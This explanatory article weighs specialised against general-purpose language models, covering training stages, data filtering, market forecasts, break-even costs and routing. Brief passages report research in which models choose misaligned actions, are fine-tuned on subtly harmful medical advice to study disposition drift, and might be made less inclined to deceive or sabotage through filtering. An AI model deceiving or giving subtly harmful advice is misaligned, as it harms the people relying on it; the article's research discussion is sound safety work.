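# Specialised or general-purpose language models, and what filtering training data can remove

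## What specialised models and filtered training data are

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train a neural network, which contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, by feeding it text and tuning the parameters until it predicts well what comes next. The best-known models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose, meaning that developers train them on text from many fields for many kinds of task. Developers train or adapt a specialised model for a single field or task, such as medicine, programming or reading contracts. People disagree about whether specialised models will displace general ones in the market. A separate safety question is whether developers can control a model's knowledge and behaviour by choosing its training text.

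The border between the two kinds is a matter of convention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, counts the biology model Evo 2 as general-purpose because users can adapt such models to many tasks within biology. Evo 2 would count as specialised if models were classified by the field they cover.

### How text becomes a model

Models read text in tokens, chunks often shorter than a word. In the IBM explainer *What is a domain-specific LLM?*, Stryker gives the example of the gene name BRCA1, which a standard model might cut into "B", "R", "CA" and "1", while a model for genetics could treat it as one token. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) converts tokens into disk space at about four bytes each, or roughly four letters of English.

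Language models are trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with public data and code for every stage. Pretraining came first and used nearly all the text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including web pages and academic papers. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering, and then came a short stage on long documents. These stages produce a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of answers in which one is better, and then is rewarded for answers that meet set criteria. Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens in all, under 1 percent of the total.

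*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Some researchers call the same stage annealing. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the word "midtraining" reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. The size of the stage varies a lot. In SmolLM3, another small open model, everything between the first stage and post-training totals 3.2 trillion tokens, compared with 8 trillion in the first stage.

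Both knowledge and traits can enter a model at any of these stages, and a model can have one without the other. Knowledge means facts and procedures that the model can state or use, such as the dangerous dose of a common painkiller. A trait, which many papers call a propensity, is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as reassuring people who have taken that dose.

Models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining, because that stage contains most of the text. Later stages can add more, for example when a developer trains a finished general model further on a large set of radiological images. A model's traits also seem to depend partly on training before post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1 percent of the training text. The share of test questions on which the base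 model picked the misaligned action fell from 45 to 9 percent. Adding such documents only in midtraining produced most of the benefit.

A small set of examples at the end of training can also give a model a trait. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) used two sets of answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, one subtly harmful and one correct. It fine-tuned models (trained existing models further on a small set of examples) on blends of the two sets, with harmful shares from 1 to 99 percent. Both sets cover the same subject matter and differ only in the kind of advice they give, so a filter that looked for medical vocabulary would have trouble telling them apart.

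### Ways to make a specialised model

The most laborious way to make a specialised model is to train it from scratch on one field's data. BloombergGPT is a finance model with 50 billion parameters, and its training data included 363 billion tokens of financial text. Only training from scratch can produce a specialised model that doesn't contain a general-purpose one, and only if the developer keeps general text out of the training data.

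Continued pretraining takes a finished general model and trains it further on a large body of text from one field. The model still learns by predicting text, as it did in pretraining. Fine-tuning uses far less material and usually aims at a task or a style. In Stryker's example, a law firm might fine-tune a model on several thousand of its own memos. In both cases the general model is still there underneath. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a quotation from Jain and colleagues (2023), who concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them.

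Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Some researchers have managed it with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Whether the student contains a general model depends on where it started. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models. The name of one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, indicates that it began as a model from Qwen, a general-purpose family. A student that starts from random numbers and is trained only on a teacher's answers about one field could learn only what those answers convey.

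The cheapest option leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A company writes instructions that confine a general model to one job and connects it to a document store, from which software fetches relevant passages and adds them to each question. This second part is called retrieval-augmented generation. The product looks specialised to a customer, but the general model is intact, including any information it contains on subjects the company does not want it to discuss. AI agents, which are software in which a language model plans and calls other programs, are often built in a similar way. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, describes most of them as general models restricted by prompts to a small part of their skills.

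This matters a great deal for safety, because four of the five routes normally start with a model that has already been trained on text about almost everything. It may not matter much commercially, since a buyer cares whether the product does the job.

### Small and specialised are different properties

People often conflate a model's size with its specialisation. In a comparison table in *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era*, Chen and Varoquaux (2024) describe large models as "general-purpose" and small ones as "task-specific". They note that no accepted threshold separates small from large, and they treat size as relative. A model with 8 billion parameters is large beside BERT, which has 110 million, but small beside GPT-4. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* uses a more practical test, counting a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary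 consumer device. Most models under 10 billion parameters met that test in 2025.

All four combinations exist:

| | General-purpose | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Olmo 3 7B (7 billion parameters) | xLAM-2-8B, for calling software tools (8 billion) |
| Large | GPT-3 (175 billion) | BloombergGPT, for finance (50 billion) |

Several of the models that the position paper cites to show how capable small models have become, such as Microsoft's Phi series and Hugging Face's SmolLM2, are general-purpose models. Their scores show that a model can be made smaller and stay useful, but provide little evidence about whether narrowing a model to one field improves it.

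### What data filtering does

Data filtering means removing chosen material from the training data before a model is trained, whereas unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. Researchers use "forget domain" for the subject they want to keep out and "retain domain" for everything the model should still learn. These terms fit unlearning better, since filtering is meant to stop the model from learning the material at all. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as the forget domain and treated biology as the part of the retain domain most at risk. They used medicine as a stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show truly dangerous abilities.

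O'Brien and colleagues built a typical filter to remove biology that could bear on weapons. A separate language model drew up a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter kept any training document with fewer than two of these terms, which cleared about 91 percent of documents with little computation. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a document is to belong to the forget domain. The filter then removed documents that scored above a threshold. In midtraining, the keyword list alone removed 9.36 percent of documents, and the list followed by the classifier removed 4.96 percent.

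Two numbers describe how well such a filter works:

- Precision is the share of removed material that deserved removal.
- Recall is the share of unwanted material that the filter removed.

Suppose a collection holds a million documents, of which 1,000 belong to the forget domain. A filter removes 2,000 documents, including 900 from the forget domain. Its recall is 90 percent and its precision 45 percent, so it misses 100 unwanted documents and removes 1,100 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for removal generally raises recall and lowers precision, so the developer has to choose a balance between them. A common choice is the threshold that maximises the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, which is 0.6 in this example.

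High recall matters because models can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted French phrases. This is also why they filter single tokens, while others filter whole documents. If one paragraph of a long article gives medical advice, a document filter must either drop the article or keep the advice. A token filter can keep the article but stop the model from learning to predict the medical words.

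Precision and recall also depend on the sample that researchers use to measure them. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested several classifiers on documents that language models had written for the purpose. The classifier with the best F1 score, 0.96, did badly as the second step of a real filter. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on questions about weapons than one trained without any filtering. The researchers suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

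### Three purposes of filtering

Developers filter training data to improve its quality, to remove dangerous knowledge, and to shape the model's traits. The methods are similar, but success at one of these goals does not necessarily show that filtering can achieve another.

Quality filtering is meant to produce a better model. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of web text, was made with a simple classifier that selects pages with educational value. Such a filter does not target any subject for removal, and it can even work against safety by concentrating a subject that developers might want to remove. Rathi and Radford wanted to study removing medical knowledge, and they trained on FineWeb-Edu because its filter had concentrated enough biomedical text for their unfiltered models to learn some medicine. Models that they trained on the ordinary version of the collection did poorly on the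 relevant tests.

Filtering for dangerous knowledge targets a particular subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology, and Chen and colleagues did it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This kind of filtering is especially appealing for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their parameters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which draws on a meeting of more than 100 scientists and officials, describes curating and filtering training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

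Filtering for traits targets behaviour, such as insulting or deceiving people, that can appear in text on any subject. *Safety Pretraining* sorted web text into safe and unsafe, rewrote unsafe passages as safer narratives and added examples of refusals. In one comparison, Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI systems from the training data.

Results from filtering one kind of content do not always hold for another. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes from the studies so far that removing whole fields of science or engineering can produce durable safeguards, while filtering for toxicity, or for narrower scientific topics, does not. This is a reason for caution about Chen and colleagues' suggestion that filtering out papers on deception and sabotage might leave models less inclined to either. They may be right, but their experiments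 measured knowledge and ordinary abilities, not traits such as an inclination to deceive.

### What "replace" could mean

A forecast that specialised models will replace general ones could mean that specialised models will handle most calls, which are the individual requests that software sends to a model. Advocates of small models have roughly this in mind. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends small models as the default for most agent work and large ones as a fallback for the hardest cases.

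It could also refer to most spending, which may not go to the models that handle most calls. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* puts the cost of running a model with 7 billion parameters at a tenth to a thirtieth of that of a model with 70 to 175 billion. If prices are proportional to costs and small models handle 90 percent of calls, all of equal length, large models would still receive between 53 and 77 percent of the money. Chen and Varoquaux found in September 2026 that smaller models remain very popular on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, but download counts there don't show how often people use a model or what they pay.

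A stronger reading is that the best model in each field will be a specialised one. This is a claim about performance, and a general model could still give the best medical answers even if most calls went to cheaper specialised models. The strongest reading is that general-purpose models will disappear. Neither of the two papers on small models makes this claim, since both keep a large general model in reserve.

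People who expect specialised models to win argue that most paid work for language models is narrow and repetitive, and that a model made for the task can do it well enough for much less money. Others expect general-purpose models to win, arguing that broad training also improves performance within each field, so specialised models keep falling behind the next general one. Those who favour narrow models for safety would accept some loss of performance because a model cannot provide information it never learnt.

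## The case that specialised models will take over

Companies give language models a lot of repetitive work, such as sorting support emails or copying figures out of invoices, and this work doesn't require knowledge of subjects like medieval history. Once a small model can do such a job as well as a large general one, the company has little reason to keep paying for the large one. Until then, each call to the large model produces another example for training its replacement.

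### The argument from software agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, argues that small models are powerful enough for most of the calls that software agents send to language models, suit those calls better and cost less.

The evidence on capability comes from published test scores. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on commonsense reasoning and code generation while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B outscored GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, much larger general models of the time, at calling software tools. The xLAM result is more relevant because Phi-2 is small but not specialised. NVIDIA makes two of the seven model families on the list.

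The claim about suitability starts from the fact that programs, not people, read most of an agent's output. A program that expects JSON, a common format for structured data, will fail if the model answers in another format. A general model can produce many formats and occasionally uses the wrong one, whereas a company can fine-tune a small model to use only one. The software that runs a model can also block any token that would break the required format. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* recommends this technique for small models, but it works on large ones too, which reduces the small model's advantage.

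A better argument for specialised models is that companies send general models a lot of text telling them how to behave. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* used monitoring data from more than a thousand of the software company's customers to estimate that standing instructions made up 69 percent of the text that applications sent to models in March 2026. Fine-tuning can build some of those instructions into a small model, so a company using it no longer pays to send them with every call.

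The NVIDIA researchers say that small models are ten to thirty times cheaper to run, and that fine-tuning one takes only a few hours of computing on graphics chips. A company could correct a fault in a small model overnight, while correcting a large one might take weeks.

### Moving an agent to small models

The NVIDIA researchers also set out a procedure for replacing the large model inside a working agent:

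1. The company logs every call the agent makes to the model, apart from conversations with people. It keeps the prompt, the answer and any use of tools.
2. Once it has 10,000 to 100,000 examples, it removes personal and confidential details.
3. Software groups similar calls together, which reveals recurring tasks such as working out what a user wants or summarising one type of document.
4. For each task, the company picks candidate small models by their test scores, licence terms and memory needs.
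5. It fine-tunes each candidate on the examples for its task. It can also use distillation, with the large model as the teacher.
6. It retrains the small models from time to time on new logs, along with the program that decides which model gets which call.

The procedure is practical because ordinary use produces the training data. A task that comes up 2,000 times a day would yield 100,000 examples in 50 days. However, the answers in the logs come from the large model, so a specialised model trained on them learns its mistakes too, unless somebody removes the wrong answers first.

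The researchers estimated what share of the calls in three open-source agents specialised small models could reliably handle. Their estimates were about 60 percent for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with roles such as architect and engineer, 40 percent for Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70 percent for Cradle, which operates programs through screenshots and simulated clicks. They left planning, debugging and unexpected errors to large models. The researchers based these estimates on what each agent does and did not swap the models and measure the results, so the figures mainly show what advocates expect.

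### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that a large model will beat a small one of the same generation at any language task, however narrow. Its supporters cite scaling laws, the observed patterns in how models improve with more parameters and training data. The NVIDIA researchers reply that scaling studies compare models of a single design, although small models can benefit from a different one. They add that these studies leave out fine-tuning, and that a small model can use more computation on each answer.

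Fine-tuning is the strongest of these replies, but a company can fine-tune a large model as well. The larger model's advantage then depends on how much room the task leaves for improvement. If both models read 99.9 percent of invoices correctly, the larger one offers almost no benefit. In open-ended work such as diagnosis or software design, a stronger model can keep finding better answers.

Another version of the objection is that large models have a "semantic hub", a hypothesised mechanism that combines meaning from different languages and types of data, and that small models have no room for one. The researchers answer that agents split hard problems into steps so simple that this kind of understanding adds little. Datadog's figures cast some doubt on whether agents do this. In its data, 59 percent of requests to agents led to a single service call and only 18 percent led to three or more.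 Datadog takes this as a sign that most agents are still built as one block, though the count could miss steps inside a single service.

The economic objection is harder to answer. A provider of a general model keeps its machines busy by pooling requests from thousands of customers, while a company's own specialised model may sit idle all night. If a server costs the same however much it is used, running it at a tenth of its capacity makes each call ten times as expensive as at full capacity, which would cancel a tenfold saving. The company also has to pay engineers to maintain the model. The NVIDIA researchers accept that this view is valid and that the answer depends on the case, though they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help.

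They also accept that the industry may continue on its present course. They cite an estimate of $57 billion invested in the cloud infrastructure that hosts large general models. They blame the slow uptake of small models on general-purpose benchmarks and a lack of publicity. They decline to give a timeline, which makes their forecast hard to prove wrong.

### Reasons beyond the cost of a call

Some organisations would want their own model even if it saved no money. A hospital or defence contractor may be unable to send its records to an outside provider, but it can run a small model on its own computers, offline if necessary. Gartner, which sells technology research and advice, recommends small open models for this purpose on its web page *Domain-Specific Language Models*, including to organisations that want to keep their AI systems under national control. However, many general-purpose models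 can also be downloaded for on-site use.

A large laboratory can't easily copy a company's private data. An insurer's past claims, with the decisions its staff made on them, may be the best training set for handling that insurer's claims. A field with a few hundred practitioners may also never justify a large laboratory's attention, but could support a small firm that knows it well. A company can use its private data to fine-tune a model, or keep the data in a document store and let a general model look it up. Gartner advises buyers to consider the second option because specialised models can still make things up.

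Auditability is a more mixed argument. A company that holds its own copy of a model can freeze it, test it and show an auditor exactly which version made a decision. Customers of an outside provider have less control. In March 2026 GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests Datadog examined, although OpenAI had already withdrawn it from ChatGPT and its future for business customers was uncertain. Gartner also promises that specialised models will bring better data transparency and explainability. That is doubtful for most of them, because fine-tuning a general model does not reveal what text its original developer trained it on. Training from scratch would solve this, but Gartner says fine-tuning is usually more efficient.

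### Gartner's forecasts

Advocates of specialised models often quote two predictions from Gartner. One, from April 2025, is that by 2027 organisations will use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general-purpose large ones (Gartner, 2025). Gartner calls this "usage volume" but gives no unit or method. The unit matters because a call that sorts an email may involve a few hundred tokens, while one about a large program may involve tens of thousands. Small models could easily handle three times as many calls while processing less than half of the text.

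The other prediction is from Gartner (2025), which said in July 2025 that more than half of the generative AI models used by enterprises would be specific to an industry or business function by 2027, up from 1 percent in 2024. By October, Gartner (2025) was giving the date as 2028. These are shares of models rather than calls, so a bank that sends 95 percent of its calls to one general model and the rest to two fine-tuned ones would already count as two-thirds domain-specific.

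Gartner's definition is also broad. It includes general models that a company has fine-tuned, and the April announcement lists retrieval from a document store as another way to create a specialised model. Both forecasts could therefore come true even if almost every specialised model in use were built on a general-purpose one.

Gartner has a commercial interest in the subject. On its page about domain-specific models, it urges technology vendors to add them to their product plans, predicts that the models and the applications built on them will bring in $131 billion in 2035, and invites vendors to fill in a form for guidance. The forecasts may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them because Gartner has not published its method.

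In July 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that customers would spend $4.9 billion on specialised generative models that year and $23.4 billion on general ones, which it calls foundation models. The specialised share would rise to about 17 percent, from 12 percent in 2025. If both kinds kept growing at the rates forecast for 2026, spending on specialised models would overtake spending on general ones in about 2030. That would require spending on specialised models to keep growing by 210 percent a year, and such fast growth from a small base rarely lasts that long. Gartner also said in 2025 that foundation models would remain the largest area of spending in the coming years.

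### What companies use and pay for

Records of actual use usually sort models by maker or size, so they provide only indirect evidence about specialisation. That evidence favours general-purpose models, often cheap ones.

felixkrauth (2025), in *State of LLMs on the Application Layer*, analysed data from more than 20,000 organisations that monitor their applications with a service called Langfuse. All of the 15 most used models in September 2025 were general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. GPT-4o mini, a cheap version of GPT-4o, came first with 14.2 percent. Adding up the models sold as "mini", "nano" or "Flash" gives about 44 percent of use. The share of models from outside these three companies rose from 10 to 24 percent in a year, which Langfuse partly attributes to specialised models, but that group also includes general models from other developers.

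Surveys disagree about which company leads in enterprise spending on models. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the venture-capital firm a16z, gives OpenAI about 56 percent of what large companies spend on models. The investment firm Menlo Ventures gave OpenAI only 25 percent of the enterprise market in mid-2025, behind Anthropic with 32 percent, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. In both surveys, a few developers of general models hold most of the market. Menlo also found that closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, ran 87 percent of enterprise workloads, so companies that run an open model on their own premises were a small minority of the market it surveyed.

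The best evidence on model size comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) examined more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Among open models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share over the year to November 2025, while medium and large ones gained. The NVIDIA researchers expected the opposite. But OpenRouter's data exclude models that people run on their own machines, and small models are the easiest to run that way, so total use of small models may have grown, as Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai blog post promoting a tool that tracks local use, makes the same point but provides no figures of its own.

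### When a specialist pays for itself

Whether a company should build a specialist depends largely on how many calls it makes. If the specialist costs F to build and s per call to run, and a general model costs g per call, the specialist pays for itself after F/(g − s) calls. Suppose, using invented prices, that a specialist costs $200,000 to build and $0.001 per call, while a general model costs $0.010 per call. Each call saves $0.009, so the company breaks even after about 22 million calls. If the general model's price falls to $0.002, the saving shrinks to $0.001 and the company needs 200 million calls to break even.

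| General model, per call | Specialist, per call | Calls to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $0.010 | $0.001 | 22 million |
| $0.005 | $0.001 | 50 million |
| $0.002 | $0.001 | 200 million |
| $0.002 | $0.0002 | 111 million |

In the last row, the specialist also becomes five times cheaper to run. It is still ten times cheaper than the general model, but the company needs five times as many calls to break even as in the first row, because each call saves one-fifth as much money.

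The time to break even also depends on when the general model's price falls. At 2 million calls a month, the company would break even after 11 months at the original price. If the price fell to $0.002 a call after six months, the company would have saved $108,000 by then, and recovering the other $92,000 would take nearly four more years. The specialised model might be out of date long before that, since Langfuse's data suggest that a model stays in wide use for only about six months.

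OpenAI made a price cut of this size in July 2026. It sells its GPT-5.6 model in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, and its *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes the cheapest as intended for "cost-sensitive, high-volume workloads". Luna launched at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. OpenAI then cut those prices by about 80 percent, to $0.20 and $1.20, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported. Willison (2026) wrote that the cut "completely changes the landscape" for lower-priced models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists large-scale document analysis and the classification of customer interactions among the jobs that can become economical. Advocates of specialised models recommend them for the same sort of repetitive tasks.

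Luna's prices are close to the invented ones. Aubakirova and colleagues found that an average request in late 2025 had about 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. A call of that size would have cost $0.0084 on Luna at launch and about $0.0017 after the price cut. The cut raises the break-even point for a specialist that costs $0.001 a call from 27 million calls to about 294 million.

Discounts on repeated instructions make the comparison worse for the specialist. OpenAI charges 90 percent less for input that it has recently processed and stored. If 69 percent of the input consists of standing instructions, as in Datadog's data, and all of it qualifies for the discount, the call costs about $0.0009, excluding the fee for storing the instructions. The specialist would then never pay for itself. But many companies don't get this discount. In Datadog's data, only 28 percent of calls to models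 that support such storage reused any stored input. A specialist that no longer needs the instructions might also cost less than $0.001.

Advocates of specialised models can fairly object to the assumed building cost. If a company already has clean data and the fine-tuning takes a few hours, the project might cost $20,000, and the specialised model would break even after 20 million calls, even at the general model's lower price. They can also point out that low prices may not last, and that a company with its own model has some protection if prices rise again. OpenAI reported that software improvements had cut its serving costs by 20 percent, which accounts for only part of an 80 percent price cut. The rest may reflect other efficiencies or a thinner profit margin, at a time when, according to Axios, OpenAI faced pressure from cheap Chinese models.

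### Routing between models

Companies can use several models and route each call to the cheapest one likely to handle it well. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* describes a typical design. A program called a router sends the call to a small model suited to the task. Software then checks that the answer has the right format and that the model's estimated uncertainty is below a set limit. If the answer fails, another small model tries to repair it, and if the repair fails too, the call goes to a large model.

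The saving depends on what share of calls reach the general model. If every call starts with the $0.001 specialist and 10 percent go on to the $0.010 general model, the average cost is $0.002 per call, ignoring checks and repairs, and the $200,000 investment pays off after 25 million calls. If the general model costs $0.002, it takes 250 million. Even before the building cost, routing is more expensive than sending every call straight to the general model if more than 90 percent of calls reach that model at the higher price, or more than 50 percent at the lower one.

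Published estimates of the savings should be treated with caution. The survey cites earlier work, FrugalGPT, in which a chain of models nearly matched the accuracy of the best single model at about 98 percent lower cost. The survey's own table estimates that a small model backed by a large one costs 18 percent as much as the large model alone, but it labels the values "representative" and tells readers to fill in their own measurements. The survey also counts a task as successful if the answer has a valid format and the tool runs without an error. A small model that confidently copies the wrong amount from an invoice would pass both checks, so the task would never be passed to the large model.

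Routing supports coexistence more than replacement. The survey reserves large models for combining information across open-ended subjects, answering questions that document retrieval can't, making complex repairs to large programs, and making safety-critical judgements in unfamiliar conditions. By the NVIDIA researchers' own estimates, large models would still handle between 30 and 60 percent of calls.

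Many companies already have the models they would need for routing. More than 70 percent of the organisations in Datadog's data use three or more models. But the average account on OpenRouter sends about 79 percent of its tokens to a single model, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026).

The small model in such a system also doesn't have to be a specialist. After the July price cut, Sol cost 25 times as much per token as Luna, which is within the tenfold to thirtyfold saving that the NVIDIA researchers give for using small models instead of large ones. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argued at the time that customers should ask how much intelligence a result requires, not "which model belongs to which task". She was selling general models, but a company can route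 between Luna and Sol without collecting training data or running a server. A specialist has to beat that arrangement, which it can do most easily when the task is stable, the volume is very large or the data has to stay on the company's premises.

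## The case that general-purpose models will stay ahead

Cheap general-purpose models make it harder for a specialised model to recoup its cost. Many people also expect general-purpose models to keep outperforming specialised ones.

### The bitter lesson

People who hold this view often start from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computation win in the end, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build their own understanding of a subject into a program see quick gains that then level off, while a method that can use more computation keeps improving.

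His first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's essay is about methods, not how many subjects a program covers. The program that beat Kasparov could only play chess, and a company that trains a medical model on ten times as much medical text, using the same methods as the large laboratories, is following his advice. His argument applies to specialised models whose advantage comes from rules that experts wrote by hand, and few of today's specialised models work that way. This weakens the analogy between specialised language models and hand-built chess programs, and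 with it the prediction that the next general model will overtake the specialised ones.

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, doubts that language models are an example of the lesson. A Go program can produce as many practice games as it needs by playing itself, but people have to write the text that language models learn from. Generated text can teach a model what a summary looks like, but it can't supply new facts. Sutton has doubts too, and said on a podcast in September 2025 that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, defends using human text, arguing that learning everything from scratch would take vastly more computation.

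Rogers' objection seems right, and it helps the case for specialised models a little. If good text matters as much as computation, a company's private records keep their value no matter how many chips a rival buys.

### Transfer between fields

Transfer means that training on one kind of data improves performance on another. If transfer is strong enough, a model trained on every subject will outperform a specialised model even in the latter's own field.

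Code is the best-studied case. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code with a text-only model five times its size. The smaller model did better on the reasoning tasks, most of which were unrelated to programming. Some early experiments were poorly controlled, though. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) points out that one of them removed code without keeping the total amount of data fixed.

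Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) fixed that problem in *To Code, or Not to Code?* by training six models that differed only in the share of code in their training data. Each model had 470 million parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens. The table gives results relative to the model trained without code.

| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
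| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | roughly maintained | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

The 8.2 percent gain in reasoning that people usually quote from this study comes from training first on equal parts code and text, and then on mostly text.

These results support training on a mixture if the goal is a good all-round model, but not the claim that breadth helps within a field. The model trained only on code did best of the six on the programming tests, scoring 2.6 times as high as the model trained on 25 percent code. Because the budget was fixed, ordinary text took the place of code. But the models were tiny, and the tests involved writing short Python functions, which is a small part of a programmer's job.

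Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, dispute even the claim that training on code improves reasoning. They defined code as working programs with the comments and explanations removed, and trained models with and without it, using other data to keep the total the same. The models trained with code scored 14 percent lower on mathematics on average and 47 percent lower on a set of olympiad problems, although results on easy school problems hardly changed.

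Zhao and colleagues think earlier studies counted too much as code. Aryabumi and colleagues, for instance, included web-page markup, which contains a lot of ordinary writing. Zhao and colleagues think the benefit came from material that mixes code with explanation, which they kept in both of their models. They also trained a classifier to recognise code and ran it on their mathematics collection, where it picked out texts laid out in explicit steps. Giving these texts a larger share of the mathematics data raised mathematics scores by about 18 percent on average and lowered programming scores by about 1 percent.

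The same experiments contain the best evidence for transfer into a specialist's field. Including mathematics data raised scores on CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, by 37 percent, even though it left less room for other data. It also lowered scores by 17 percent on a test of working out what a given program does. A developer of a competitive programming model should therefore probably include some mathematics, but a model trained only on code and mathematics would still be a specialist.

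Transfer is uneven in post-training as well. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a general model with 4 billion parameters using reinforcement learning. Training on any of four fields improved its mathematics. Science improved somewhat after training on other fields, while logic and puzzles hardly did. The researchers suspect that mathematics benefited because the pretraining data had included so much of it. If so, broad pretraining makes later training more useful, which is a better argument for general models than the pretraining experiments provide.

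### Questions that cross fields

Real work often involves more than one field. Suppose a patient has tested positive for a hereditary heart condition. Her doctor might ask a model how likely she is to have the condition and whether a doctor may warn her brother if she refuses to tell him, then ask it to draft a letter that she will understand.

Working out how likely a patient is to have a condition after a positive test takes statistics. Suppose 1 percent of people like her have the condition, and the test detects 90 percent of cases but also flags 5 percent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 such people, 10 have the condition and 9 of them test positive, along with about 50 of the 990 who are healthy. Her chance of having it is 9 in 59, or about 15 percent. A model trained only on medical text may have seen this calculation, since medical journals contain plenty of statistics, but it would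 have had less practice with arithmetic than a general-purpose model and could easily answer "90 percent".

The model would probably do worse on the legal question. Journals discuss confidentiality in general terms, but the answer depends on statutes and court decisions in the doctor's country, and a collection of medical text would leave most of those out. The model might produce a plausible paragraph on ethics without mentioning that the law decides the question. The letter would also be worse, because the model was trained mostly on text that specialists wrote for other specialists.

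Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, ran an experiment fairly close to this example. They trained models of up to 14 billion parameters from random starting values, each on worked solutions in only mathematics or only programming. These models did surprisingly well in their own field. The largest programming model solved 51 percent of a set of competition problems, compared with 60 percent for a model of the same size that had general pretraining first. But neither kind of model solved any of the problems in the other field.

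Models with general pretraining also scored close to zero in the other field after the same narrow training, including one with 7 billion parameters that had solved 10 percent of the programming problems beforehand. Part of the drop may be due to format, because the tests required answers in a set form. Even so, a buyer shouldn't assume that a specialist adapted from a general model keeps the general model's other skills.

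Advocates of specialised models would split the doctor's question and route the parts to a medical model, a calculator and a legal database. This can work, but it takes a fairly general model to identify the legal part of the question and make sure the letter gives the risk as 15 percent. Many paid tasks, such as reading invoices, don't need this coordination.

### Specialists built from general models

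Most specialised models are general models with extra training, and even those trained from scratch can still depend on general models for their training data. Hassid and colleagues started from random values, but two existing reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, wrote the mathematics solutions used for training, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the programming solutions.

This is a good argument against the strongest forecast, that general models will disappear. Specialised models start from general models or learn from them, so somebody has to train the general ones. If specialised models took most of the revenue, there would be less money to train the next general model, and specialised models would eventually be worse as a result.

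Customers may not use general models directly, even if specialised models are built from them. The NVIDIA researchers' procedure uses a large model as a teacher, then stops using it for most calls. A specialised model can also outscore the model it came from on one task, because its developer can accept worse results on others. Developers of specialised models don't need a steady supply of new general models either. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep building on it for years, although it will slowly go out of date.

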